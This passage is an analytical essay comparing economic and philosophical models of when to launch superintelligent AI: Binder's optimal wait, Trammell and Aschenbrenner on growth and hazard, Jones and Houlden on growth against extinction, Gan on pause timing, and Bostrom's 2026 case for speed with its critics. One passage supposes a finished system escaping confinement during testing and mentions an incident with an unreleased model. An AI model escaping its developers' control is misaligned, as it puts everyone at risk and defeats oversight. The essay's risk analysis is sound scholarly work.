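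Ord thinks both cases are plausible and leaves open which is more likely. He says he isn't arguing that advancing progress is bad. In either case, progress could be better than stasis.

The two formulas can be combined. If a final year would be ten times as good as a present one, advancing progress by a year is worthwhile on average as long as the chance of a fixed end date is above 10 percent. For a civilisation that fills galaxies, the final year might be billions of times as good, so a very small chance would be enough. Advancing progress may therefore still look good on average under Ord's argument. But the benefit is only one more year at the final level. If the future lasts a billion years at that level, a one-in-a-billion increase in the risk of extinction cancels the benefit.

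*A longtermist case for advancing technological progress* argues in favour of speed. It says that civilisations that destroy themselves have probably spread less widely and governed themselves badly, so most of the value lies in futures ended by outside causes. It then gives a counterexample in which self-inflicted ends might be 15 times as likely, while the other futures are only 10 times as valuable. Both comparisons wrongly use the value of whole futures, because Ord's formulas depend on the value of single years. If self-inflicted ends are 15 times as likely as outside ones, advancing progress is worthwhile if a final year is more than 16 times as good as a present one. The essay also makes a more damaging concession, that hurrying may itself make self-destruction more likely, and neither formula includes that effect.

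Ord also considers lasting speed-ups, such as a change that lets people achieve in 100 years what would have taken 101. Advanced AI might speed up progress far more than that. But if it arrives a year late and then has the same effect, every later milestone is delayed by only one year, even if AI would have produced ten years' worth of progress in that year. Someone who starts a speed-up that was going to happen anyway only brings it forward. Ord makes a similar point about farming, which began independently in at least five places.

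All of this concerns advancing progress in every area at once. A company that builds AI a year early doesn't also bring forward the treaties and safety research that would otherwise have existed by then. Ord calls favouring some kinds of progress over others "differential progress". He notes that if advancing everything would be bad and advancing some parts would be good, then advancing the remaining parts is probably even worse.

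### The best year to launch

Binder's 2021 model, which produced the proof that humanity should eventually deploy even a very dangerous system, deals with AI separately from other progress. It assumes that humanity can launch a superintelligent system whenever it likes. A safe launch secures the future for good, and an unsafe one causes extinction. If humanity waits T years, its chance of a good outcome is

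P(T) = e^(−hT) × (1 − p(T))

The first factor is the chance of surviving the wait, and the second is the chance that the launch is safe. Taking logarithms and differentiating gives the proportional rate at which P changes:

P′/P = −h − p′ / (1 − p)

Here p′ is the rate at which the transition risk p changes, which is negative while safety improves. Waiting helps as long as −p′ / (1 − p), the proportional growth rate of the chance of a safe launch, is greater than h. The best launch date is when the two are equal.

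Now let p start at 10 percent and fall continuously at a rate s of 5 percent a year, so that p = 0.1 × e^(−sT). Humanity should then launch when p has dropped to h / (s + h), and the wait is

T = (1/s) × ln(0.1 × (s + h) / h)

| Yearly loss while waiting | Best wait | Transition risk at launch | Chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.56% | None | 10% | 90% |
| 0.1%, close to Ord's figure for everything except AI | 33 years | 2% | 94.9% |
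| 1 in 87,000, the likely upper bound on natural extinction | 122 years | 0.02% | 99.8% |
| 2 in 10 billion, the loss of galaxies | 341 years | 4 in a billion | Over 99.9999% |

The last row uses c in place of h because reducing the future's value by some fraction has the same effect on the calculation as reducing the chance of having a future by the same fraction.

Missing the best date by a few years does little harm. With h at 0.1 percent, waiting 10 years raises the chance of a good outcome from 90 to 93 percent, and waiting another 23 years adds less than two percentage points.

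The long waits in the table don't depend on safety research eventually eliminating all the risk, which would be hard to believe. If one percentage point of the risk can never be removed, the 33-year wait falls only to 31 years, and the 122-year wait to 120. A risk that research can't reduce makes every launch date worse, so it gives little reason to choose one over another.

The rate of safety progress matters much more.

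| Yearly fall in transition risk | Best wait if h is 0.1% | Best wait if h is 1 in 87,000 | Best wait if only galaxies are lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | None | None |
| 1% | 10 years | 447 years | 1,542 years |
| 5% | 33 years | 122 years | 341 years |
| 20% | 15 years | 37 years | 92 years |
| 50% | 8 years | 17 years | 39 years |

If safety work does not reduce the risk, waiting has no benefit, and losing even a few galaxies to delay is a reason to launch at once. Very fast safety progress also shortens the optimal wait, because the work is soon done. With h at 0.1 percent, the optimal wait is longest, at about 38 years, when the risk falls by around 2.5 percent a year. If the risk falls by less than 0.9 percent a year, no wait is worthwhile.

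Nobody knows how fast safety work lowers the risk, but that uncertainty can favour a short wait. Suppose safety work either does nothing or lowers the risk by 10 percent a year, and h is 0.1 percent. Waiting three years reduces the chance of a good outcome by about 0.3 percentage points if safety work does nothing and raises it by 2.3 if it works. The wait is worthwhile if safety work has even slightly over a 10 percent chance of working. After three years, people might also know better whether to keep waiting.

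### Why faster growth can mean less danger

In Binder's model, the background hazard is separate from technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner instead treat technology as the source of the hazard. They conclude that even if accelerating technological progress across the board raises the risk of catastrophe for a while, it usually lowers the total risk, a result that seems to support speed.

In their simplest model, each level of technology carries its own yearly hazard. The chance of surviving for good is e^(−X), where X is the sum of the hazards over all future years. Suppose civilisation has to spend 50 years at a hazard of 0.1 percent, 50 at 0.3 percent and another 50 at 0.1 percent before it becomes safe. X is then 0.25, and the chance of survival is 78 percent. If progress is twice as fast, civilisation spends 25 years at each level and its chance rises to 88 percent. People alive at the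 time might still think the acceleration was a mistake, because they would reach the most dangerous level 25 years sooner.

If technology never becomes safe enough, X is infinite and catastrophe is certain at any speed. So in this model a general acceleration either helps or makes no difference. Stopping is the worst choice, because the current hazard then lasts forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate this by imagining a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly hazard may have been much lower then, but people would have to live through the twentieth century's nuclear standoffs again. If such shocks happened often enough, one of the standoffs would presumably end in disaster.

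The first model gives no reason to expect that technology will become safe. The second adds a planner who can give up some consumption to reduce the hazard. When people are poor, they adopt dangerous technology because the extra goods matter a lot to them. As they get richer, extra goods add less to their welfare and they have more to lose, so they spend a growing share on safety. The hazard rises and then falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. Long-term survival is possible only if the benefit of extra consumption falls quickly enough. Otherwise the planner keeps accepting too much danger, and catastrophe eventually comes.

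Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which the hazard is now 0.1 percent a year and begins to fall in about 25 years. In this example, civilisation has a 65 percent chance of surviving. Jumping ahead by ten years of technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. If the same jump also raised the transition risk from AI by two points, it would lower the chance of survival overall.

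*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes an earlier version of the argument, in which faster growth brings more danger each year but fewer dangerous years overall, because society sooner becomes rich enough to spend heavily on safety.

The result applies to AI only with major qualifications. It concerns acceleration in which safety tools advance along with everything else. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example where safety policies improve on a fixed timetable, regardless of technological progress. Accelerating the technology can then reduce the chance of survival to zero. Building AI early while safety research keeps to its old schedule looks more like this example than like balanced acceleration. They also assume that governments choose the best policy, at least eventually, but cite work by Shulman and Thornley arguing that actual policy is far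 from optimal.

The danger may also come from developing new technology rather than from having it. If doubling the speed of development doubles the yearly danger, civilisation faces twice the danger for half the time, so the total stays the same. If it quadruples the yearly danger, perhaps because people have less time to check each experiment, the total doubles. Good policy can offset this, especially when one safety measure covers many experiments. For example, testing a city's wastewater for new diseases covers every laboratory there, while each laboratory needs its own safety equipment.

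In a version from December 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner look for the growth rate that minimises total risk and find that it is typically positive and "may easily be high". The best rate depends on how much risk comes from existing technology and how much from developing new technology. Suppose that at today's speed, existing technology contributes 10 points of total risk and new development contributes 2.5, and that doubling the speed halves the first figure and doubles the second. Total risk is then lowest at twice today's speed, where each source contributes 5 points. If the starting figures are reversed, half of today's speed is best. People who think AI is the main danger can therefore accept the model and still want to slow down.

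### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023, published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024), Charles Jones asks how much extinction risk people should accept in return for faster economic growth. He starts with a simple model in which society chooses how many years to run a powerful AI. Each year raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent chance of extinction, a figure Jones says he made up. To simplify the mathematics, he assumes that all the growth and danger arrive at once and that survivors enjoy the higher consumption forever.

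Society should keep running the AI until

value of a year of life / yearly consumption = growth rate / yearly extinction risk

In the United States, people value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so the left side is roughly 6, while the right side is 10. As people get richer, a year of life becomes more valuable relative to extra goods, and the left side eventually reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people consume more.

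| γ | Best time to run the AI | Increase in consumption | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 27% | 2% |

When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare, so people accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times as rich. When γ is 2 or more, welfare has a ceiling. On Jones's figures for a γ of 2, a person's welfare today is 6 and the ceiling is 7, so people would accept at most a 1 in 7 chance of extinction to go from today's living standards to infinite wealth. If the extinction risk is 2 percent a year instead of 1, society shouldn't run the AI at all, whichever value of γ is right.

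The one important exception is if AI helps people live longer. The gain is then years of life, which are also what people would lose in extinction, and extra years don't lose value the way extra consumption does. Jones finds that such gains can justify accepting large risks, and Bostrom (2026) bases his case for speed on them.

The simple model assumes that society can't make the AI safer by waiting, and that the economy never grows again if society turns the AI down. Both assumptions matter a great deal for timing. The second makes AI look much better than it should, because the economy would usually still grow without AI, but more slowly. Houlden removes both assumptions in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*. If the economy grows by 2 percent a year without AI, the best length of time to run the AI drops from 37 years to 15 in one case and to zero in another.

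Houlden also tests a six-month pause that lowers the yearly extinction risk from 1 percent to 0.95 or 0.9 percent. The pause helps only if extra consumption keeps much of its appeal and either the planner discounts the future very little or the pause achieves the larger reduction. Otherwise it does net harm, because it delays the benefits of faster growth and the planner gives later benefits less weight. The pause can raise the discounted value of the future by as much as 3.27 percent, while the losses in unfavourable cases are around 0.4 percent. Houlden also calculated the best length of pause, and at first found that it was zero in many cases. According to a correction in August 2025, the original code had failed to find the true optimum, and the results from new code favour a pause in some further cases.

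A planner who can wait might also pay for more safety research. The first model took AI's existential risk as given, but Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, lists a follow-up paper on how much society should spend to reduce it.

### Rivals and pauses that fail

None of these models includes a competitor who might launch first. We can add one to Binder's. Let k be the yearly chance that a rival launches while humanity's more careful developers are waiting, and let R be the risk that the rival's launch causes extinction. Waiting is then worthwhile as long as

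s × p > h × (1 − p) + k × (R − p)

In the earlier example, p is 10 percent, s is 5 percent and h is 0.1 percent. Suppose the rival's launch would carry a 30 percent risk. If the rival has a 1 percent chance of launching each year, the best wait falls from 33 years to about 8. If the annual chance is above about 2 percent, the careful developers should launch at once. Many people would put it far higher, which explains why competition so strongly influences arguments about pausing.

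The effect comes from the rival's carelessness, not from competition itself. If the rival is equally careful, R equals p and the extra term disappears. The term also disappears if a treaty keeps everyone from launching, so an enforceable agreement would restore the full 33 years.

Binder points out that governments may also want to launch earlier than would be best for humanity, because they care especially about their own survival. Suppose safety improves by 10 percent a year. With a background hazard of 0.1 percent, humanity should launch when the transition risk falls to about 1 percent. A government that sees a 1 percent yearly chance of its own destruction, perhaps in a nuclear war, would launch when the transition risk is still about 9 percent.

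Binder concludes that publishing a safety technique could increase the danger by making the system just safe enough to tempt such a government to launch it. This seems less likely than it sounds. If a technique cut the risk from 12 percent to 8, the government would launch at a risk of 8 percent, but without the technique it would have launched about three years later at 9. Publishing would do harm only if something else, such as a treaty, would have stopped the government during those three years.

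A pause could also become permanent, and a yearly chance of that has the same effect as h. A chance of 0.1 percent cuts the best wait from 33 years to 19, and a chance of 0.5 percent cuts it to zero. Bostrom warns too that poorly implemented pauses "could do more harm than good".

### Safety research that needs better models

Binder's example assumes that safety improves at the same rate whatever AI systems exist. This is doubtful for a wait of 33 years, let alone 341. Researchers might run out of useful work without stronger models to study, or they might learn much faster once they had them. If so, the timing of a pause matters as well as its length.

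Gan examines this with a model of the 18 months between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. Based on the AI Futures Project's judgments, Gan assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. To fit those judgments, Gan also assumes that a month of safety research at the usual pace removes 8.3 percent of all later danger, which is far faster than 5 percent a year. Putting the 75 and 8.3 percent figures into Binder's formula, with h at 0.1 percent a year, gives a best wait of about six and a half years.

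In Gan's model, the danger of waiting comes from the AI systems already in use. A month's pause is worthwhile if

m × A > w

where A is the danger still ahead, m is the share of it that a month of research removes, and w is the danger from running the current models for that month. At the start, the current models are fairly safe and nearly all the danger lies ahead, so pausing is very valuable. Near the end, the current models are dangerous themselves. With the usual amount of safety research, a pause does more harm than good if it starts after about month 16.

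In Gan's figures, a 12-month pause at the very start lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent if the computing power normally used to build stronger models goes to safety research instead. This assumes that what researchers learn from early models still protects people from much stronger ones. If half of that knowledge goes out of date along the way, and stronger models also make safety research three times as productive, the best time to start the pause moves to about month nine. Bostrom's 2026 paper includes a model in which a later pause can be worth more because stronger models make safety research more productive, but in Gan's figures, tripling that productivity isn't enough by itself to make waiting better.

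Gan leaves the rival out of the model but includes a rule that no milestone may arrive more than 12 months late, roughly the time a rival would need to catch up. Regulators might want to guarantee both this deadline and a limit on monthly risk, which Gan's example sets at about 1.6 percent for each of three companies. They can do so only if safety research is at least 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes. If it is less productive, they will have to accept more risk or a longer delay, and they have to write the rules before they know how productive it is.

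When to pause matters less than whether to pause. In the case where month nine is the best time, a pause in that month lowers the chance of catastrophe by 47.9 percentage points, compared with 44.8 for a pause at the start.

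## Bostrom's 2026 case for speed from the lives of existing people

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If advanced AI could cure diseases and reverse ageing, it could have saved many of the people who die while humanity waits for it. Bostrom bases his 2026 case for speed on this loss. The case depends on counting only the people who are alive now, but it needs no premise about the Sun or the galaxies.

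### The exception in the 2003 paper

Bostrom had already made part of this argument in his 2003 paper on astronomical waste. After telling utilitarians to put safety first, he considered the person-affecting view. On that view, if nobody now alive will live to see space settled, extinction would take an average of about 40 years from each living person. He thought preventing extinction would then be very important, but on a similar scale to fighting poverty, hunger and disease.

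The answer changes if some living people might survive long enough to use the galaxies' resources themselves. Bostrom thought technological forecasts were too unreliable to put the chance of this below 1 percent. Even a 1 percent chance of billions of years of life could be worth an enormous amount to the person who has it. That person benefits only if humanity survives and they are still alive, so they have to weigh speed against safety. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of part of his 2014 book, includes the same point.

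Bostrom's 2003 argument relied on benefits on a cosmic scale, while his 2026 argument requires only medicine good enough to keep people as healthy as they were at 20.

### Forty years against 1,400

The simplest model in the 2026 paper compares launching a superintelligence now with never launching one. Bostrom assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, medicine holds everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once. With x as the chance of failure, launching increases life expectancy if

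(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97 percent. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", only more slowly.

He later told a reader that he had picked 1,400 "somewhat arbitrarily". A much smaller gain would still justify a large risk in this model. If a superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 percent, or 67 percent if life also became twice as good.

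The model assumes that everyone gets the treatment, which several readers doubted. If only one person in 100 lived the extra 1,360 years, the average would rise from 40 years to about 54, and the limit would fall from 97 percent to 25 percent. The model also treats death as the worst outcome. One reader objected that a nearly successful launch could leave most people in permanent servitude to whoever controlled the AI, which might be worse than dying.

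### How long to wait

The choice between now and never leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make the system safer. Bostrom's next model has almost the same form as Binder's, but the danger of waiting is that individuals die rather than that humanity does. If safety work reduces the risk p at a continuous rate s, the best wait is

T = (1/s) × ln(p × (m₀ + s) / (m₀ − m₁))

where m₀ is the yearly chance of dying before the launch, 1 in 40, and m₁ is the chance after a successful launch, 1 in 1,400. With a starting risk of 20 percent that falls by 10 percent of its value each year, this gives about eight months.

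Bostrom then adds three refinements one at a time. The table shows how each changes the best waiting time for four combinations of starting risk and yearly safety progress.

| What the model includes | 5% risk, falling 50% a year | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 80% risk, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 6.8 months | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 14.3 years |
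| 3% yearly discount added | 7.5 months | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 75.8 years |
| Life twice as good after launch added | No wait | No wait | 6.7 years | 27.1 years |
| Risk aversion added | 4.4 months | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 31.7 years |

In the model, launching at once is the best choice in nearly every case if the starting risk is 1 percent, the superforecasters' figure. If safety work achieves nothing, launching at once is best in the first version of the model even at a risk of 95 percent, but at 99 percent it is best never to launch.

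Discounting favours waiting here because it reduces the value of the extra centuries of life after a successful launch much more than it reduces the loss from dying in a failed one. At 3 percent a year, 1,400 expected years count as only about 33, while 40 count as about 18. But if life would be much better after the launch, discounting can favour speed, because an impatient person doesn't want to wait for the improvement.

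Improving life after the launch strengthens the case for speed only up to a point. Even if that life were infinitely good, people would still want the best possible chance of reaching it. With the 3 percent discount and 10 percent yearly safety progress, waiting is worthwhile whenever the risk is above about 34 percent, however good life after the launch would be.

Few people would stake their lives on a coin toss that might double their remaining years, and the last row allows for this. Bostrom uses an estimate from health economics that makes a life twice as long about 1.67 times as valuable. This still implies quite a high tolerance for risk. If we ignore the discount, someone with these preferences would accept up to a 40 percent chance of immediate death to double their remaining life. With these preferences and a 50 percent starting risk that falls by 10 percent a year, the optimal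 launch date in the model comes when there is still a one-in-five chance of killing everyone.

The model also exaggerates how many people die during a short delay. A yearly death rate of 1 in 40 would mean more than 200 million deaths a year, but the actual figure is 62 million, about 0.75 percent of the population. Forty years is a reasonable average for remaining lifespan, but the model spreads the deaths evenly over time, whereas most people alive today are fairly young and will die decades from now.

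Using the actual death rate in Bostrom's formula raises the best wait before launch from eight months to about 11 years for a 20 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year. Allowing for the ageing of today's population would shorten this wait slightly. With discounting and a doubled quality of life, the wait for a 50 percent risk rises from 6.7 years to about 11.

At the actual death rate and a 20 percent risk, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than about half a percentage point. At Bostrom's death rate, it would have to lower the risk by about two points. The 126-day delay that Gould and Bostock estimated for Amodei's proposal would have to lower it by about 0.2 points at the actual death rate. About 21 million people would die in those 126 days, so the delay would do serious harm even though the required safety gain is small. On the impersonal view, counting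 only lost galaxies, a reduction of 7 parts in 100 billion would be enough.

### Why he would hurry first and pause later

Safety research may progress faster once researchers have a finished system to study. Bostrom therefore divides the wait into two phases. The first lasts until developers can build advanced AI, and the second is a deliberate pause between building it and deploying it widely.

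During the first phase, researchers have only weaker systems and theories about what will come later. Bostrom assumes that they reduce the risk by 5 or 10 percent a year. Once the real system exists, they can test it in confinement, alter it and use its abilities to help with the work. He calls the resulting burst of progress a "safety windfall". In his examples, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years, 25 percent for the next year, 5 or 10 percent a year for the next five years, and 2 percent a year after that.

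At those rates, a risk of 20 percent drops to about 10.5 percent in the first 16 months, then falls by 5 percent a year to about 8 percent after another five years. If the system is ready now, the optimal pause in the model is therefore 1.3 years for a starting risk of either 20 or 50 percent, and 6.3 years for 80 percent.

Suppose the first phase would normally take 20 years, with the risk falling by 5 percent a year, but a planner could skip it. For starting risks of 20 and 50 percent, the best plan in the model is to build the system immediately and then pause for 1.3 years, a strategy Bostrom summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The planner gives up 20 years of slow safety progress to reach the fast progress sooner, while more of the people now alive can still benefit.

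The lengths of these pauses mostly follow from his assumptions. Waits of 3.6 months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years recur in his results, and these are exactly the times at which he assumes safety research slows down. If the burst of rapid progress lasted five years instead of 16 months, the recommended pause would probably be much longer. Nobody knows how long the burst will last, because nobody has yet had such a system to study.

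The two-phase model also assumes that catastrophe can happen only at launch, so it treats an undeployed system as harmless. OpenAI's halt in September 2026 followed an incident with an unreleased research model. If a finished superintelligence could escape during testing, hurrying to build one would bring forward some of the danger the pause is meant to reduce. Bostrom does allow for other dangers during the pause, such as new bioweapons. When he doubles the death rate in that period, the best pause for a system that is ready now and carries a 20 percent risk falls from 1.3 years to 6.6 months.

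A planner would also need some way to pause. Bostrom is most comfortable with a leading developer using up its own lead, because the pause then ends when a competitor catches up. But he puts current leads at "a small number of months", which might cover a 3.6-month pause but not one of 1.3 years. A longer pause would need help from governments, and he suggests that the United States and China might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed time. He also warns that a pause could drag on without anyone deciding to make it permanent. People might lose their nerve and put off the launch each time the date arrived. Or healthy decision-makers might postpone it for decades, and their equally healthy successors might do the same. He thinks competition would probably prevent this, but he is more concerned about cases where a single dominant developer or an international body controls the timing.

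In another model, planners don't know how dangerous the system is, so they start by treating seven levels of risk, from 1 to 99 percent, as equally likely. They test the system each time safety work has cut the risk by a fifth, and its chance of failing equals the risk at that moment. A system with a 20 percent chance of killing everyone therefore passes four times out of five.

Even such weak tests help, because planners can launch sooner after a series of passes and later after failures. In one scenario, tests lengthen the average wait from 3.9 years to 5.05 and lower the risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 percent. In another, they shorten the wait by about two years and slightly raise the risk. The gains are small, from less than 0.1 percent to about 3.6 percent of expected value. Bostrom adds that tests help only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

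### Who would want an early launch

The best launch date for a person depends on their age and circumstances. An 85-year-old may not live through a five-year pause, while a healthy 20-year-old almost certainly will. People who are poor or in pain also have less to lose if the launch fails and more to gain if it succeeds. Bostrom argues that a society that gives extra weight to its worst-off members should therefore launch sooner than his main models suggest.

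This would change if years of life beyond about 70 added little value. The old would then have little to gain, while the young could lose most of a normal life. Bostrom doubts that people value life this way, and thinks many confuse living longer with being frail for longer. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

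People also care about one another, so a grandmother might accept a later launch to protect her grandchildren, while they might accept an earlier one to save her. Bostrom thinks these concerns roughly cancel out. His calculation covers only affection between people already alive and leaves out any wish for humanity to continue.

### Killing 97 percent to save 3

In a footnote, Bostrom says that we could treat the risk as the expected share of the population that dies. One reader pointed out that the simple model then gives the same score to a 97 percent chance that everyone dies and to a plan that is certain to kill 97 percent of people so that the other 3 percent can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the second plan monstrous. The reader added that the first is even worse for anyone who cares at all about future generations, since the survivors of the second could have children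 and rebuild.

Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy, not when it would be acceptable. He also said that killing people may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the numbers are the same. And killing a random 97 percent leaves the survivors far better off than the victims, and some people would consider that inequality an additional wrong.

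His first reply is right, but it is a large concession. If a 97 percent limit isn't a guide to which risks are acceptable, the waiting times aren't either, because they come from the same kind of calculation. As the reader noted, the optimal choices in the later models also include gambles that would be horrifying if the expected deaths were certain killings. With a starting risk of 50 percent that falls by 5 percent a year, the optimal launch comes when the risk is still 32 percent.

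The difference between killing people and letting technology advance is also less clear than Bostrom suggests. A company that deploys a system it thinks has a one-in-three chance of killing everyone does more than let technology advance. It doesn't intend the deaths, which matters morally, but it chooses to impose the risk.

The same reader worried that the launch would never come, because each new run of the model would give another three-year wait. That would happen only if safety work stopped. The remaining wait shrinks as the risk falls, and someone who runs the basic model again after a year will get the same best launch date.

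### Children and the survival of humanity

In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines that everyone chooses to live for a thousand years in a way that prevents them from having children, so human history ends when they die. On the person-affecting view, which counts only the welfare of existing people, this is a good choice. Many people would still feel that something terrible had happened, and the view leaves that loss out.

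Some readers objected that Bostrom had misdescribed existing people, who do care whether humanity goes on. Bostrom answered that governments behave more as if they were serving their current citizens than as if they gave equal weight to everyone who might live. He said they spend much less on nuclear waste and climate change than on present comforts, and leave debts for later generations to pay. One critic replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to human extinction.

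The critic seems right about this. Another commenter cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people didn't find extinction uniquely bad when asked in the most straightforward way. But they could still think extinction is worse than the deaths alone, and even a modest concern for the future changes Bostrom's results.

One reader tested this by running the basic model for people willing to give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With an initial risk of 20 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, the wait before launch grew from eight months to 11 years. Expected life fell from 1,120 years to 1,008, while the risk at launch fell from nearly 19 percent to about 6 percent. Every launch in the basic table came at least four years later, although the extra wait doesn't reduce the risk where safety work makes no progress.

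Bostrom defends the exercise as a way of finding out what the person-affecting view implies. He doesn't endorse that view as the whole truth, and he has written about the impersonal view in other papers. He also sets aside what he calls "arcane" considerations, including digital minds that might deserve moral concern, aliens, and the possibility that we live in a simulation. He thinks these matter but would obscure the simpler points. He ends the paper by denying that its analysis supports any particular policy on its own.

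### Consent

Häggström doesn't think these disclaimers are enough. In *Full speed ahead!*, he accuses Bostrom of setting up a motte-and-bailey, a tactic in which someone advances a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. Here the bold claim would be that the world should hurry, and the modest one that this conclusion follows from a particular moral view. Häggström fears that policymakers will remember only the bold claim. Bostrom's paper gives some grounds for this fear, since it calls surgery the appropriate analogy for superintelligence without adding that this holds only on the person-affecting view.

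He also doubts that most people would accept anything like the risks in the tables. He thinks most wouldn't accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for a life of a thousand years. He offers no survey, and very sick people might answer differently from healthy ones. Bostrom has no such survey either, and his measure of risk aversion comes from studies of ordinary health choices, which may not apply to a gamble with everyone's life.

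Häggström's most important complaint is that Bostrom never discusses consent. A heart patient decides whether to have an operation and bears most of the risk, whereas a company that launches superintelligence decides for eight billion people, including those who would have refused. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, so he proposes requiring the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

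This would also give dying people a vote, and they might have strong reasons to choose speed. Häggström's objection would be much weaker if a majority consented, though the minority would still face a risk it had rejected. If a majority refused, Bostrom's calculation would show at most that they had misjudged their own interests, which is a weak justification for risking their lives.

### Longer lives without superintelligence

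A delay is less harmful if people can live longer in the meantime. Bostrom gives the example of a treatment, expected within five years, that would cut age-related decline by 90 percent. Most people could then expect to be alive in 50 years, so it might make sense to postpone superintelligence until then and use the time to make it much safer.

He also tests a more extreme case in which the death rate falls to 1 in 1,400 as soon as the system is ready. With a 3 percent discount and a starting risk of 80 percent, the best pause rises from 6.3 years to 18 in one scenario. At a 1.5 percent discount, it reaches nearly 34 years. The pause stays finite because people would still want the better life that superintelligence might bring.

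One reader objected that Bostrom never estimates how likely such treatments are, although he discusses the speed of safety research in great detail. Assuming that progress against ageing will come only from superintelligence makes the case for speed look stronger than it is. Bostrom agreed that longevity medicine would be a good way to make longer waits worthwhile. He thinks progress has been slow so far, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He sees this as another reason to start any pause as late as possible, when more capable AI can help with the medicine.

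Readers also suggested cryonics, which means freezing people after death in the hope that later technology can revive them. Bostrom thinks there is a decent chance that present methods already preserve people well enough, but hardly anyone uses them, and he sees formidable social obstacles to changing that. If everyone who died during a delay had a 50 percent chance of revival after a successful launch, the delay would lead to roughly half as many permanent deaths. Persuading people to accept either freezing or a one-in-five chance of extinction would be hard, but freezing might be the easier of the two.

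### Cosmic stakes and human haste

On the person-affecting view, a year's delay at today's death rate loses about 0.7 percent of what is at stake. This is roughly 35 million times the share lost to receding galaxies on the impersonal view. Someone who argues that AI is worth building because trillions of future people depend on it, and worth building now because 170,000 people die every day, is combining an impersonal reason to build it with a person-affecting reason to hurry.

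That argument includes future people if AI succeeds but leaves them out if it fails. If they count fully, an AI catastrophe also prevents their lives. Even on Bostrom's lower estimate from 2003, the 62 million people who die each year are about 1 part in 10²³ of the future lives at stake, so weighing all lives equally leaves almost no reason to hurry for the sake of people dying now. Barnett avoids this inconsistency by rejecting the cosmic stakes and arguing only from the benefits to living people.

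Someone unsure whether the person-affecting or the impersonal view is right can give weight to both. Suppose we weigh the two equally and measure losses as a share of what is at stake on each view. If we use Ord's background hazard for the impersonal view, a year's delay loses about 0.4 percent, compared with about 0.7 percent on the person-affecting view alone. Giving more weight to future generations therefore weakens the case for haste and lengthens the delay that can be worthwhile.
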